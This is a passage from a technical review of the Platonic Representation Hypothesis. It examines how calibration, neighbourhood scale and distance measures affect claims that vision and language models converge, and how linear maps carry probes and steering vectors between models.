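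Despite its name, the strong hypothesis of Dhimoila and colleagues is closer to separate readers than to rotation with scaling. If ψᵢ can be any function, the equation requires only that the generator and the model together be injective, which is the empty kind of recoverability. Dhimoila and colleagues give the hypothesis content by also assuming that each point in X has only a few non-zero entries, which serve as its concepts, and that a sparse autoencoder can supply ψᵢ. Anyone who meets the word "strong" in this literature should therefore check what the map between models is allowed to do and whether it has to be right for each input.

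### Observations that would favour each claim

The separate-readers claim would gain support if, for a long list of concepts fixed in advance, probes of one simple kind beat their controls in every capable model. A concept that passed in one model and failed in another of equal ability would count against the claim, though not decisively. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, distinguish the form of a representation from its universality, since a model might encode a concept along a curve, where a linear probe misses it, and still share that concept with other models. They add that models might share distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. A list of labelled examples would not include those distinctions.

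The claim that one linear map relates two models' representations is riskier, because it predicts that a map fitted on some concepts will also work for concepts left out of the fitting. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* reports success of this kind between language models. A part of the representation that no linear map can carry over would be evidence against the claim. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) describes such a part in 44 vision and language encoders, where a shared component of meaning aligns linearly but a private component, tied to each model's capabilities, does not. If so, one map could carry over the shared concepts without carrying over the whole vector.

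A direct test of the strong form compares the best unrestricted linear map with the best rotation with scaling, on the same new inputs. If the rotation does as well, the models agree on distances. Neighbour overlap can't replace this test, because neighbours can stay the same while distances change. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured relational structure and distances separately across vision and language models, both among close neighbours and over the whole set of inputs. After correction for chance, relational structure converged at both scales. When the measure required stricter agreement on distances, alignment was weaker and rose less with model capacity. This result favours a claim between the weak and strong forms, that models increasingly agree on how inputs are related but not on how far apart they are.

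A shared geometry is not enough to show that two models' individual neurons match. One test is to rotate one model's vectors at random, which mixes its neurons together but preserves the geometry. If the neurons matched one to one before the rotation but not after it, the match depended on the individual neurons. If they match just as well after the rotation, the match came from the shared geometry.

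## Whether the measured convergence survives closer tests

If the strong form is right, the distances between inputs should become more similar across models as the models become more capable. Huh and colleagues' main evidence is that neighbour overlap between vision and language models rises with capability, but two models can give an input the same neighbours and still place them at different distances. In 2026, four groups of researchers re-examined this comparison, each starting from the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. They tested whether chance could produce the rise, whether it continues on larger test sets, and whether it extends to distances.

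### Chance scores that grow with the model

A similarity score means little until one knows what unrelated models would score on the same test. Gröger and colleagues show that this chance level rises for centred kernel alignment (CKA) as models get wider and deeper.

Suppose two models turn n inputs into vectors of d₁ and d₂ numbers and have nothing in common. The numerator of CKA compares every neuron of one model with every neuron of the other. Each comparison gives a value close to zero, but CKA squares the values before adding them, so they cannot cancel. For uncorrelated neurons of variance 1, the expected sum of the squared covariances is

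d₁·d₂ / (n − 1)

CKA divides by the size of each model's own kernel, which leaves a chance level that grows roughly in proportion to width divided by the number of inputs. This ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8 among the vision and language models compared. In simulations with pure noise, raw CKA approached 0.8 as the ratio rose.

Width also inflates CKA when two models share some signal. For a simple model of partly shared signals, Gröger and colleagues prove that the measured CKA tends to 1 as the vectors get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed, whatever the true similarity. In a very wide space, independent inputs lie almost equally far from one another, so any two models this wide have nearly the same table of distances. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) avoids this problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1) for n inputs, does not depend on width.

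Reporting only the best-matching pair of layers also raises the score expected by chance, especially for deeper models, which have more pairs to choose from. A 12-layer model and a 32-layer model have 384 pairs between them. Larger language models tend to be both wider and deeper, so raw CKA with a vision model could rise with size even if the representations became no more similar.

Permutation calibration corrects for both effects. For a pair of models, it works as follows:

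1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, using the same shuffle at every layer. Recompute all the scores and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat step 2 several hundred times.
4. Put T and all the shuffled results in one list, sort it, and find the value τ that about 95 per cent of the list does not exceed. With 500 shuffles, τ is the 476th of 501 values in ascending order.
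5. Rescale the real score:

T_cal = max( (T − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

With a threshold of 0.30, a real score of 0.44 becomes (0.44 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 0.20. A score that does not beat the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. Shuffling breaks only the link between image and caption and leaves each model's vectors unchanged, so there is no need to derive the chance level of each measure separately. Repeating the search over layers in every shuffle also corrects for that search.

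Gröger and colleagues checked the calibration method by feeding the same inputs to pairs of unrelated random networks. Raw CKA rose with width, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. They then applied the method to 204 pairs of models, drawn from 12 language models and 17 vision transformers, and measured how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability. For linear CKA, calibration lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which they computed on fewer pairs, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mKNN with k = 10, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

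Because a correlation of 0.45 remains, "largely disappears", as they describe the change, is about as strong a claim as the result supports. The similarity itself persisted, with all 204 pairs scoring significantly above chance on both the global and local measures. Its growth with capability, which is what "convergence" refers to, weakened.

They also tested distances among close neighbours, using a version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby inputs, and found no alignment after calibration. From these results they propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis: networks with different objectives, data and modalities converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships.

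Gröger and colleagues present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Two models with the same distances must have the same neighbours, so the Platonic claim implies the Aristotelian one, but not the reverse. Huh and colleagues' main evidence, neighbour overlap, passes the test but gives the strong form little support.

### Which layer sets the threshold

The threshold τ comes out of a search over layers, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that this search can by itself erase a trend in CKA. They calculate the average chance score for one pair of layers and m inputs:

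√(PR_A · PR_B) / (m − 1)

The participation ratio (PR) measures a layer's effective number of dimensions. It is near 1 when one direction dominates and large when the inputs spread evenly over many directions. PR varies between layers of the same model, so the highest shuffled score tends to come from the layers with the highest PR, while the highest real score may come from other layers.

Suppose, for example, that a small language model has a best real score of 0.40 and a large one has a best score of 0.45, each at a pair of layers with a chance level of 0.20. Calibrated against that level, the scores are 0.25 and 0.31, so similarity rises with size. But suppose the large model has another layer whose chance level is 0.35. The shuffled search finds that layer and τ rises to about 0.35. The large model's calibrated score then drops to 0.15, so similarity now appears to fall with size for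 the same two models.

Shi and colleagues looked for this effect in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score over all pairs of layers, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Range of sizes (parameters) | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
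| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Taken at face value, the −0.85 would mean that larger LLaMA models resemble vision models less than smaller ones do. In the first three families, the largest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew by 0.024 with each doubling of the parameters, while the largest chance level grew by only 0.0063, and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept the same sign in all four families. They conclude that whether global convergence occurs is still an open question.

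This is a good reply to the claim that the global trend was an artefact, but it does not establish that the trend is real. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute three sizes each, too few for any trend to reach statistical significance. The group had predicted that calibrating each pair of layers separately, before taking the maximum, would preserve the sign of the LLaMA-1 trend, but the sign flipped and the trend came out at −0.88. They had also registered a prediction that calibration would noticeably weaken the Pythia trend, and it did not.

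Two further results are hard to reconcile. A debiased version of CKA has an average chance score of zero at every pair of layers, so calibration should hardly affect it. Shi and colleagues find that calibration changes its trend by 0.06 or less, yet Gröger and colleagues report that the correlation between their unbiased CKA and capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. The results may differ because the groups computed the estimator differently, or because one pooled several families of language models and the other kept them separate.

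The trends also depend on how extreme values are handled. Huh and colleagues clip unusually large entries before scaling each vector to length one. With clipping, and after subtracting the chance average, the BLOOMZ models show rising trends at mid-depth, of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. With scaling but no clipping, the trends become −1.00 and −0.92. So even the growth in neighbour overlap, which held up well under calibration, can reverse in one family of models through a change in data preparation alone.

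### Ten neighbours among fifteen million

The Aristotelian hypothesis depends on what "local" means. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1 per cent, and in such a small collection the photograph nearest to a picture of a car may be the only other vehicle. Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours among a million Wikipedia pairs and then among 15 million captioned images from the web.

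The nearest neighbours got closer with more data. With a million pairs, the average cosine between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 for the vision model DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 for the language model OpenLLaMA. But the neighbours differed between the two models. Their mKNN fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the filter had missed, such as the same picture shifted by a few pixels.

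Koepke and colleagues explain this using a car. Given enough pictures, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same model of car, whatever its pose. Both matches are sensible, and they differ only when the collection is varied enough to contain both.

Pairs of models from the same modality, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so the fall was not equally large for every pair. When k grew with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1 per cent, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable.

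The growth with capability followed the same pattern. On a million pairs, better language models no longer overlapped more with DINOv2 than weaker ones did at k = 10, but they did when k covered 1 per cent of the collection. Koepke and colleagues use this result to reply directly to the Aristotelian hypothesis. The local similarity that survived calibration was measured over neighbourhoods of about 1 per cent of the data, which they regard as coarse, category-level structure. They interpret the surviving "local" similarity and the vanishing "global" similarity as two views of the same coarse overlap.

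Shi and colleagues answer that keeping k fixed while enlarging the set changes the test. When k is 10, a neighbour counts towards the overlap only if both models place it among the ten nearest to the input. In a larger set, the ten nearest neighbours are closer to the input and their distances differ less. Small disagreements between the models about distance, which would not matter among a thousand inputs, can therefore replace most of the ten nearest among a million.

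As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs from COCO, the median mKNN of 15 vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 at k = 10. When score is plotted against set size on logarithmic axes, a slope of 0 means that the score does not depend on set size, and a slope of −1 means that doubling the set halves the score, as happens by chance. Language models that differed only in their random starting point had a median slope of −0.01, so their overlap hardly changed. The median was −0.21 for pairs of vision models and −0.57 for a vision model paired with a language model. When k was the same percentage of the set, the median scores for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by no more than 4 per cent.

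Koepke and colleagues agree that a fixed k becomes a finer test as the collection grows, so the two groups differ only over what failing that test means. Failure refutes the exact version of the strong form, because models whose distances agree up to a single scaling factor have the same ten nearest neighbours in a collection of any size. An approximate version could still be true, since small errors reorder near neighbours without changing the overall arrangement much. But the errors between vision and language models are clearly larger than those between two models of the same modality.

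Huh and colleagues suggested that the gap might arise because captions omit much of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues tested this by having the AI model Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into object classes. They compared models by representational similarity analysis (RSA), which lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each model and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. Longer captions raised the agreement at first, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words.

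Vision–language pairs then reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the RSA that vision models reached with one another, but 83 to 92 per cent of the CKA. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the inputs vary most, which are the ones on which vision and language agree. When the researchers kept only the three largest directions of each representation, RSA was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Models of one modality agreed on the smaller directions, so these were not just noise.

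Koepke and colleagues conclude that each modality organises fine detail consistently but in its own way. They describe vision and language models as having overlapping *Umwelten*, borrowing the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as one kind of organism perceives it. Their result within single ImageNet classes fits the claim about fine detail less well, because vision–language pairs there agreed 77 to 85 per cent as much as pairs of vision models did, a larger share than over the whole collection. Even a 500-word caption leaves out much of a photograph, so the experiment weakens the missing-information explanation but does not rule it out.

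The group also checked whether the original trend continues in newer models, using the original 1,024 pairs and 55 language models. They used the line relating capability to alignment in the older models to predict alignment in models that beat the strongest older one, Llama-3-70B, on at least one benchmark. The prediction failed on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, with R² between −1.75 and −0.58. A negative R² means that the line predicts worse than guessing the new models' average. The line still had some predictive value on HellaSwag and on the prediction of Wikipedia text, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49.

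These results suggest that alignment has levelled off, at least with DINOv2, the only kind of vision model used. The same saturation appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but a stronger kind of vision model might raise the limit. Koepke and colleagues leave to later work the test in which the models on both sides improve.

A further experiment reveals more about the measure than about the models. In ordinary data, one picture has many good captions and one caption fits many pictures, but the Wikipedia set pairs them one to one. When the group added as many as 12 generated images per caption, or 11 generated captions per image, mKNN fell even with k set to 1 per cent of the number of items in the set. A picture's nearest neighbour was now often another picture for the same caption, and the score did not count such matches properly. The group regards this fall as a limitation of mKNN.

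### A tree without lengths

You et al. object to the Aristotelian conclusion on different grounds. mKNN compares only which inputs are nearest to each other, while CKA covers the whole set of inputs and depends on distances. A contrast between their results could therefore come from either the range of inputs compared or the use of distances. Separating these explanations requires a measure that covers the whole set but ignores distances.

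Their choice is the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. One can build it by adding the shortest available link again and again, skipping any link between two inputs that already have a connection. Take the apple, orange, lorry and bus of the earlier example, as the vision model arranges them. The tree links apple to orange and lorry to bus, and then adds one long link between a fruit and a vehicle. A tree over n inputs always has n − 1 links, so the overlap between the trees of two models, T_A and T_B, is

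|T_A ∩ T_B| / (n − 1)

The score counts the links the trees share and ignores their lengths. You et al. computed it for the same 204 pairs of models, with permutation calibration. Every pair scored significantly above chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size, as mKNN did. The rank correlation between the two scores across the pairs was 0.968. They conclude that convergence in relations extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the global structure.

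Shi and colleagues question how global this measure is. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If a tree connected an input only through longer links, replacing one of them with the nearest-neighbour link would shorten the tree. These nearest-neighbour links always make up at least half of a tree. In 136 vision–language pairs, they made up 84 to 85 per cent of each tree and about 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared. The tree overlap therefore mostly repeats a neighbour overlap with k = 1, so its high correlation with mKNN is expected.

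Anything the tree adds is in the remaining links, such as the one between a fruit and a vehicle. At mid-depth, 93 per cent of model pairs shared more of these links than expected by chance, and at the last layer all pairs did, so the models have some common structure beyond nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues could not establish that this structure grows with model size. The trend among the BLOOMZ models at the last layer was 0.57, with a corrected p-value of 0.23. Global convergence in relations therefore remains unproven, though the re-analysis does not refute it.

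The other half of the experiment by You and colleagues adds distances step by step, and the objection to the tree does not touch its results for neighbours. They divide each model's distances by a typical large distance in that model, so that overall scale drops out. Each neighbour or link that two models share then counts with the weight

w = exp( −|log d_A − log d_B| / τ )

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two models. (This τ is a tolerance and has nothing to do with the calibration threshold.) If one length is 10 per cent greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 at τ = 0.01.

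At those three settings, shared neighbours retained 85.6, 39.2 and 5.8 per cent of their unweighted score, and shared tree links retained nearly the same. A stricter tolerance lowers every weight, so some of this fall is automatic. If the differences in log distance followed an exponential distribution with an average of 0.16, or roughly one part in six, the retained shares would be 86, 38 and 6 per cent. This roughly suggests that the models' distances to shared neighbours differ moderately and seldom match to within 1 per cent. One part in six may be a small or a large error, depending on how much the distances themselves vary.

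The change in the trend is more informative about convergence. As the tolerance tightened, the increase in alignment with model size flattened for both language and vision models, and for both neighbours and tree links. You et al. found the same pattern with another distance measure, which adapts to the local spread of the data, and in 143 pairs of video and text models.

### Criteria in order of strength

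The four studies apply different tests to largely the same models, and Shi and colleagues explain much of the conflict by ordering these tests by strength. They call one test stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. For exact agreement, the main order, from strongest to weakest, is as follows.

| What two models must share | Score that is then perfect |
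|---|---|
| Every distance | none of the scores above requires this |
| Every distance, up to one common factor | linear CKA |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | RSA |
| For each input, the order of all the others by distance | mKNN at every k |
| For each input, its k nearest neighbours | mKNN at that k |

The strong form corresponds to the second row. The order of all distances determines the spanning tree, but the tree and the neighbour sets do not determine each other. Two models can therefore agree on either one and disagree on the other.

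On this account, Huh and colleagues claim agreement at the top of the table, but their evidence comes from the bottom. Gröger and colleagues find that agreement keeps growing at the bottom but grows little higher up, and Koepke and colleagues test the last row at finer scales. These results do not contradict one another, although the conclusions drawn from them may.

The table's ordering is strict only for perfect agreement, and real scores are far from perfect. If some error is allowed, two models can pass a loose test of distances but fail a strict test of neighbours because two candidates for tenth-nearest neighbour were almost tied. An mKNN of 0.16 or a CKA of 0.4 therefore has no fixed place in the table.

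The middle row raises a possibility that the other studies don't address. The distances in two models might have the same order and differ only by a nonlinear change of scale. Their neighbours and trees would then match, but CKA would stay below 1. Shi and colleagues prove that two training objectives can produce this pattern in a simplified setting. This would be an appealing defence of the strong form, because a single curve could convert all of one model's distances into the other's.

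They tested it on pretrained models by fitting increasingly flexible curves from one model's squared distances to the other's. After the straight-line fit, the best increasing curve explained a further 0.04 per cent of the disagreement in the median model pair at one depth and 0.12 per cent at the other. None of the 136 model pairs came near 10 per cent, the share the group had set in advance as meaningful. Almost all of the disagreement the straight line left unexplained was scatter, with some pairs of inputs closer in the vision model and others closer in the language model.

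An increasing curve changes every distance by the same rule, wherever the two inputs lie, so it cannot reproduce the effect of a linear map that stretches only some directions. In the earlier example of four words in two models, no increasing curve turns A's distances into B's, but one linear map translates A into B without error. The scatter between vision and language models is therefore evidence against shared distances, but it does not show how much of the disagreement a linear map could remove.

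## Carrying concepts from one model to another with linear maps

Researchers test whether a linear map can relate two models by fitting the map to the models' vectors and using it to carry a concept, such as happiness, from one model to the other. If the concept still works in the second model, the two may share more than the weak form requires.

### From labelled texts to a direction

To find happiness in a language model, a researcher collects texts that express it and texts that don't, runs them all through the model, and records one vector for each text, usually at the last token and at one chosen layer. Let μ₁ be the average vector of the happy texts and μ₀ the average of the rest. The simplest concept direction is the difference of means:

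Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

Adding a multiple of Δμ to the model's vectors while it writes tends to make the text happier. Researchers call this steering, and the added vector a steering vector.

The weights of a linear probe give another direction for the same concept, which may differ from the difference of means, Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain why in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. If the vectors in both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance C, which measures how much they vary in each direction within a class, the best linear probe is C⁻¹Δμ. Suppose the happy texts in a sample are slightly longer than the others, and length shifts the model's vectors a great deal. The difference of means then includes some of the length direction, but the probe gives that direction little weight.

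The gap between reading a concept and steering with it is large in practice. Sadeghi and Becker steered three language models along a series of directions ranging from the probe to the difference of means, adjusting the strength so that each direction disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. Steering along the best probe for truthfulness changed the models' answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as steering along the difference of means. In Google's Gemma, the difference of means hardly works as a probe. It scored a random true answer above a random false one only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 for guessing, yet steering along it still changed the model's answers. A carried concept can therefore pass a test of reading and fail a test of steering, or the reverse.

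### Fitting the map

A map from model A to model B needs paired data, which for language models means running the same texts through both. Least squares chooses the matrix T and the offset t that minimise

Σₓ ‖T·f_A(x) + t − f_B(x)‖²

Researchers often add a penalty on large entries of T, a method called ridge regression, to stop the map from fitting accidents of the sample. Orthogonal Procrustes minimises the same sum but allows T only to rotate or reflect, sometimes with one scale factor for everything. To find the rotation, subtract the averages from both sets of vectors, stack them as the rows of X and Y, and factor the product:

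YᵀX = U·S·Vᵀ, then Q = U·Vᵀ

U and V only rotate or reflect, and S scales each axis separately. Procrustes keeps U and V and discards S.

The earlier example of four words in two models shows how limiting the map to a rotation with scaling makes it less accurate. The direction for "animal" is (1, 0) in A and (2, 0) in B, and the direction for "French" is (0, 2) in A and (0, 1) in B. The least-squares map carries both directions exactly. The best rotation with scaling does not turn the axes and multiplies everything by 0.8. It carries "animal" to (0.8, 0) and "French" to (0, 1.6), which have the wrong lengths but point the right way. Only directions that mix the two concepts end up pointing the wrong way. For example, the step from "dog" to "cuillère" is (−1, 2) in A and (−2, 1) in B. The rotation carries A's step to (−0.8, 1.6), which has a cosine of 0.8 with B's step. A rotation can therefore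 pass a test of direction on a few well-placed concepts even when distances differ between the models.

Steering vectors and probes also transfer between models differently. A steering vector is a step in model A's space, so applying the map from A to B transfers it. A probe is a list of weights w that turns one of A's vectors into a score. To use it on model B, one first maps B's vectors into A's space with a reverse map M. Since w·(M·f_B(x)) equals (Mᵀw)·f_B(x), the equivalent probe on B is Mᵀw.

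In the four-word example, the score 2x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1 in A for every word that names an animal, is French, or both. Carrying the weights (2, 1) to B as a probe gives (1, 2), and the test works there with the same threshold. Carrying them as if they were a step gives (4, ½), and the test then misses "cuillère", which scores only ½. If the map is a rotation, both rules give the same vector.

Linear maps between representations are older than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) traces them to word translation. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues used a small dictionary to fit a linear map between the word vectors of two languages, and in 2015 Xing and colleagues restricted the map to a rotation. Model stitching applied the idea inside networks by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a learned linear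 map and checking whether the hybrid still works. Csiszárik and colleagues found in 2021 that a rotation aligned the later layers of convolutional networks as accurately as a general linear map, though these networks differed only in their random starting values.

Moschella and colleagues (2023) introduced relative representations, which describe each input by its similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs. Two models' descriptions are interchangeable without a fitted map to the extent that the angles between their representations of inputs match. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) credits this work with showing that many encoders differ mainly by maps that preserve angles.

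### Eleven concepts in three language models

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang and colleagues transferred steering vectors between the chat versions of Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Seven of their eleven concepts, including corrigibility (accepting correction) and sycophancy, came from two-choice questions. The other four, including happiness and fairness, came from contrasting prompts, such as a request to pretend to be happy or sad. For each concept, they fitted a least-squares map on that concept's own texts, used it to convert the vector, and added the result to the target model. They then repeated the test with a map fitted on the texts of a different concept.

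Their results for happiness appear below. GPT-4o mini rated the outputs from 0 to 10.

| Target model | Source of the vector | No steering | Target's own vector | Carried, map fitted on happiness | Carried, map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | Qwen2 | 5.56 | 8.52 | 9.16 | 6.34 |
| Llama2 | Llama3.1 | 5.56 | 8.52 | 8.92 | 5.72 |
| Qwen2 | Llama2 | 3.82 | 7.04 | 7.32 | 3.88 |
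| Qwen2 | Llama3.1 | 3.82 | 7.04 | 7.66 | 7.42 |
| Llama3.1 | Llama2 | 5.51 | 8.74 | 9.34 | 6.68 |
| Llama3.1 | Qwen2 | 5.51 | 8.74 | 7.72 | 7.72 |

With a map fitted on happiness, the carried vector beat the target's own in five of six cases, but the design made failure unlikely. The steering vector is a weighted sum of the vectors of certain texts, and least squares fits the map to turn those same texts' vectors into the target's. A map that does this also turns the weighted sum into the same weighted sum of the target's vectors, which is the target's own steering vector or something close to it. The results for corrigibility fit this explanation. Llama2 chose the corrigible answer with a probability of 91.2 per cent under its own vector and 91.4 per cent under either carried vector, up from 63.8 per cent without steering. The map is still necessary, since a random matrix in its place gave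 a probability near 50 per cent, about the same as guessing.

The last column is more informative. Two of the six pairs kept all or nearly all of the gain in happiness, and the other four kept less than a third. Corrigibility transferred better. Llama2's score rose to 73.6 and 84.0 per cent with maps fitted on other concepts.

Huang and colleagues count only 17 failures in 216 cases where the map was fitted on a different concept, and they conclude that different concepts share one map. But their table lists 108 such results, and 22 of them are worse than no steering. (For maps fitted on the concept itself, the table shows 10 failures in 108, while the paper reports 4 in 216.) Among the seven two-choice concepts, failures were more common when GPT-4o mini rated free text (16 of 42 results) than when the measure was the probability of the matching answer (4 of 42). Each of these concepts used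 a map fitted on another concept in the same two-choice format, so the map may have partly transferred the format.

The paper describes linear maps as only rotating and scaling steering vectors, and takes their success as a sign that models represent concepts consistently. But a least-squares map can also stretch different directions by different amounts, so its success is evidence for one shared linear map. The experiment doesn't compare it with a map limited to rotation.

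A smaller model's vectors can also steer a larger one. The main example is harmfulness, with vectors mapped from Qwen2-0.5B to Qwen2-7B. Steering made at most 54 per cent of the small model's outputs harmful, but more than 85 per cent of the large model's. The small model may have a good direction for harmfulness but be less able to write harmful text. However, the two models belong to the same family, and the map was again fitted on texts about the concept itself, so the result is weak evidence about small and large models in general.

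### Maps fitted on neutral text

If a linear map fitted without a concept still carries that concept from one model to another, the concept must have a similar relation in both models to what the map was fitted on. If every concept needed its own map, the maps would show no more than separate probes already do.

Sadeghi and Becker meet this condition for every concept, because they fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and carried probes for truthfulness and for the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews from each model to the other two. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. In all twelve combinations of concept, source and target, the carried probe's margin over guessing was 81 to 91 per cent of the margin achieved by the target's own probe.

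Steering vectors lost more than probes when carried to another model. The carried difference of means had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the target's own, a lower share than the probe's in 11 of the 12 cases. This comparison somewhat overstates the probes' advantage, because the target's own probes were almost perfect, and near the top of the scale a large loss of separation lowers the score only slightly. On a scale without this ceiling, carried probes kept 65 to 79 per cent, still more than steering in 9 of the 12 cases. The same tendency appeared for a third concept, whether a question is unanswerable for the model. Sadeghi and Becker tentatively conclude that these models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, and add that part of the loss in steering may come from the maps.

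The maps explained only 48 to 70 per cent of the variance in the target's vectors on new neutral text, and 13 to 47 per cent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, yet the probes still worked. Evidently a concept can transfer from one model to another even when most of the vector that contains it does not. This supports the weak form and goes a step beyond it, since one map served both concepts. It also means that successful transfer of a concept is poor evidence that two whole representations match.

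### The best rotation against a free map

Researchers can also repeat the earlier test of the strong form on concepts carried between models, comparing the best rotation with an unrestricted linear map. If the unrestricted map works clearly better, that would favour the weak form, because the models would share the concepts but not the distances.

Two things complicate the comparison. A rotation may do better because it has less freedom to fit accidents of a small sample. A free map's extra freedom may give it a lower squared error. Where A's vector predicts part of B's vector poorly, least squares shrinks the prediction towards the average, which lowers the error even if the parts that the models share differ only by a rotation. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared both kinds of map between models that each learned a single language, and found that the better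 map depended on the measure. Across all 36 language pairs, the free map had the lower squared error, but the rotation was better at finding the matching text by cosine, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Testing what a carried vector does in the new model avoids some of this. Sadeghi and Becker ran such a comparison for probes but not for steering, and Murphy and Brostow ran one for steering.

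| What the map carried | Measure | Free linear map | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness probes, six pairs (Sadeghi and Becker) | share of the own probe's score above guessing | 0.81–0.91 | 0.80–0.93 |
| Sentiment probes, four pairs into Llama or Qwen | as above | 0.89–0.91 | 0.93–0.95 |
| Sentiment probes, two pairs into Gemma | as above | 0.86 and 0.91 | 0.57 and 0.76 |
| Word vectors at mid-depth, 56 pairs of language models (Murphy and Brostow) | match with the effects of the target's own vector | 0.85 | 0.78 |
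| Word vectors in late layers, same pairs | as above | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Word vectors carried into image classifiers, 437 pairs | rise in the class's score; the target's own vector gives 13.5 | 3.68 | 3.10 |

For probes, the rotation is as good as the free map in ten of twelve cases. Gemma is the target in both exceptions, and another of Sadeghi and Becker's checks also suggests that Gemma differs from the other models by more than rotation and scale. If two models matched exactly up to rotation and scale, a probe could be carried equally well by the rule for probes or the rule for steering vectors. But for every pair into Gemma, probes carried by the rule for steering vectors kept only between −10 and 17 per cent of their score above guessing. So the strong form fails for Gemma as an exact claim, even though a rotation is enough to move a truthfulness probe there.

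For each word, Murphy and Brostow computed the direction at a given layer that most raises a model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many passages. Unlike a difference of means, this vector requires no labelled texts, only the model's own derivatives. They fitted each map to carry these vectors between models using 6,000 words, and tested it on 300 others that shared no stem with them. Steering a model towards "dog" should also make it favour "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they steered the target model with the carried vector and recorded how its tendency to produce each of 2,499 other words changed. The scores in the table are rank correlations between these changes and those produced by the target's own vector.

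The rotation reached 92 per cent of the free map's correlation, and 91 per cent when they carried ordinary activation vectors. They also tried a map that evens out the spread of A's vectors in all directions, rotates them, and then gives them the spread of B's vectors. It scored 0.84 and 0.77, almost as high as the free map. The rotation therefore falls short mainly because it cannot stretch each axis by a different amount, which is how the two models differ in the four-word example.

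This is the best evidence so far for something close to the strong form among language models. However, the vectors describe only single words and their effect on the output, so they may leave out much of what a model represents. Some of the agreement also exists before the trained layers process any input, since a free map between the models' fixed output vectors for words reached 0.68.

Contrary to the earlier objection, Murphy and Brostow show that a later layer can't undo every kind of stretching in the language models and image classifiers they studied. These models rescale each vector to a standard length before the next layer uses it, so that layer can undo only rotation and overall scaling. What a model computes therefore determines its angles, but this doesn't imply that two models have the same angles.

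The last row of the table comes from image classifiers that had never seen text. Rotated vectors from language models raised the score of the intended class in all 437 pairs, and the rotation again had 84 per cent of the free map's effect. The classifier's own vector had about four times the effect of either map, and related classes shared roughly two thirds of the rise. Vision models trained without labels showed no such agreement with language models in these output-based directions, although their ordinary activations do align with those of language models.

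Murphy and Brostow took the "elephant" vector minus the "dog" vector from a Llama model trained only on text, rotated it into Qwen3-VL's representation space, and added it to one half of a picture showing two dogs. In 92 per cent of such tests, Qwen3-VL then reported the new object only in that half. Because Qwen3-VL was trained on paired images and text, this is weaker evidence of convergence than the classifier result.

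### Where concept directions lie inside a model

Models may share another geometry even if they don't quite share the ordinary geometry of their vectors. Park and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring angles between concepts with the inverse covariance of a model's output vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary. In this "causal" geometry, concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether this geometry helps carry concepts between languages within a single model, using 17 models and four language pairs. They rescaled each language's vectors according to the causal geometry, fitted a rotation, and compared the result with a rotation fitted without rescaling.

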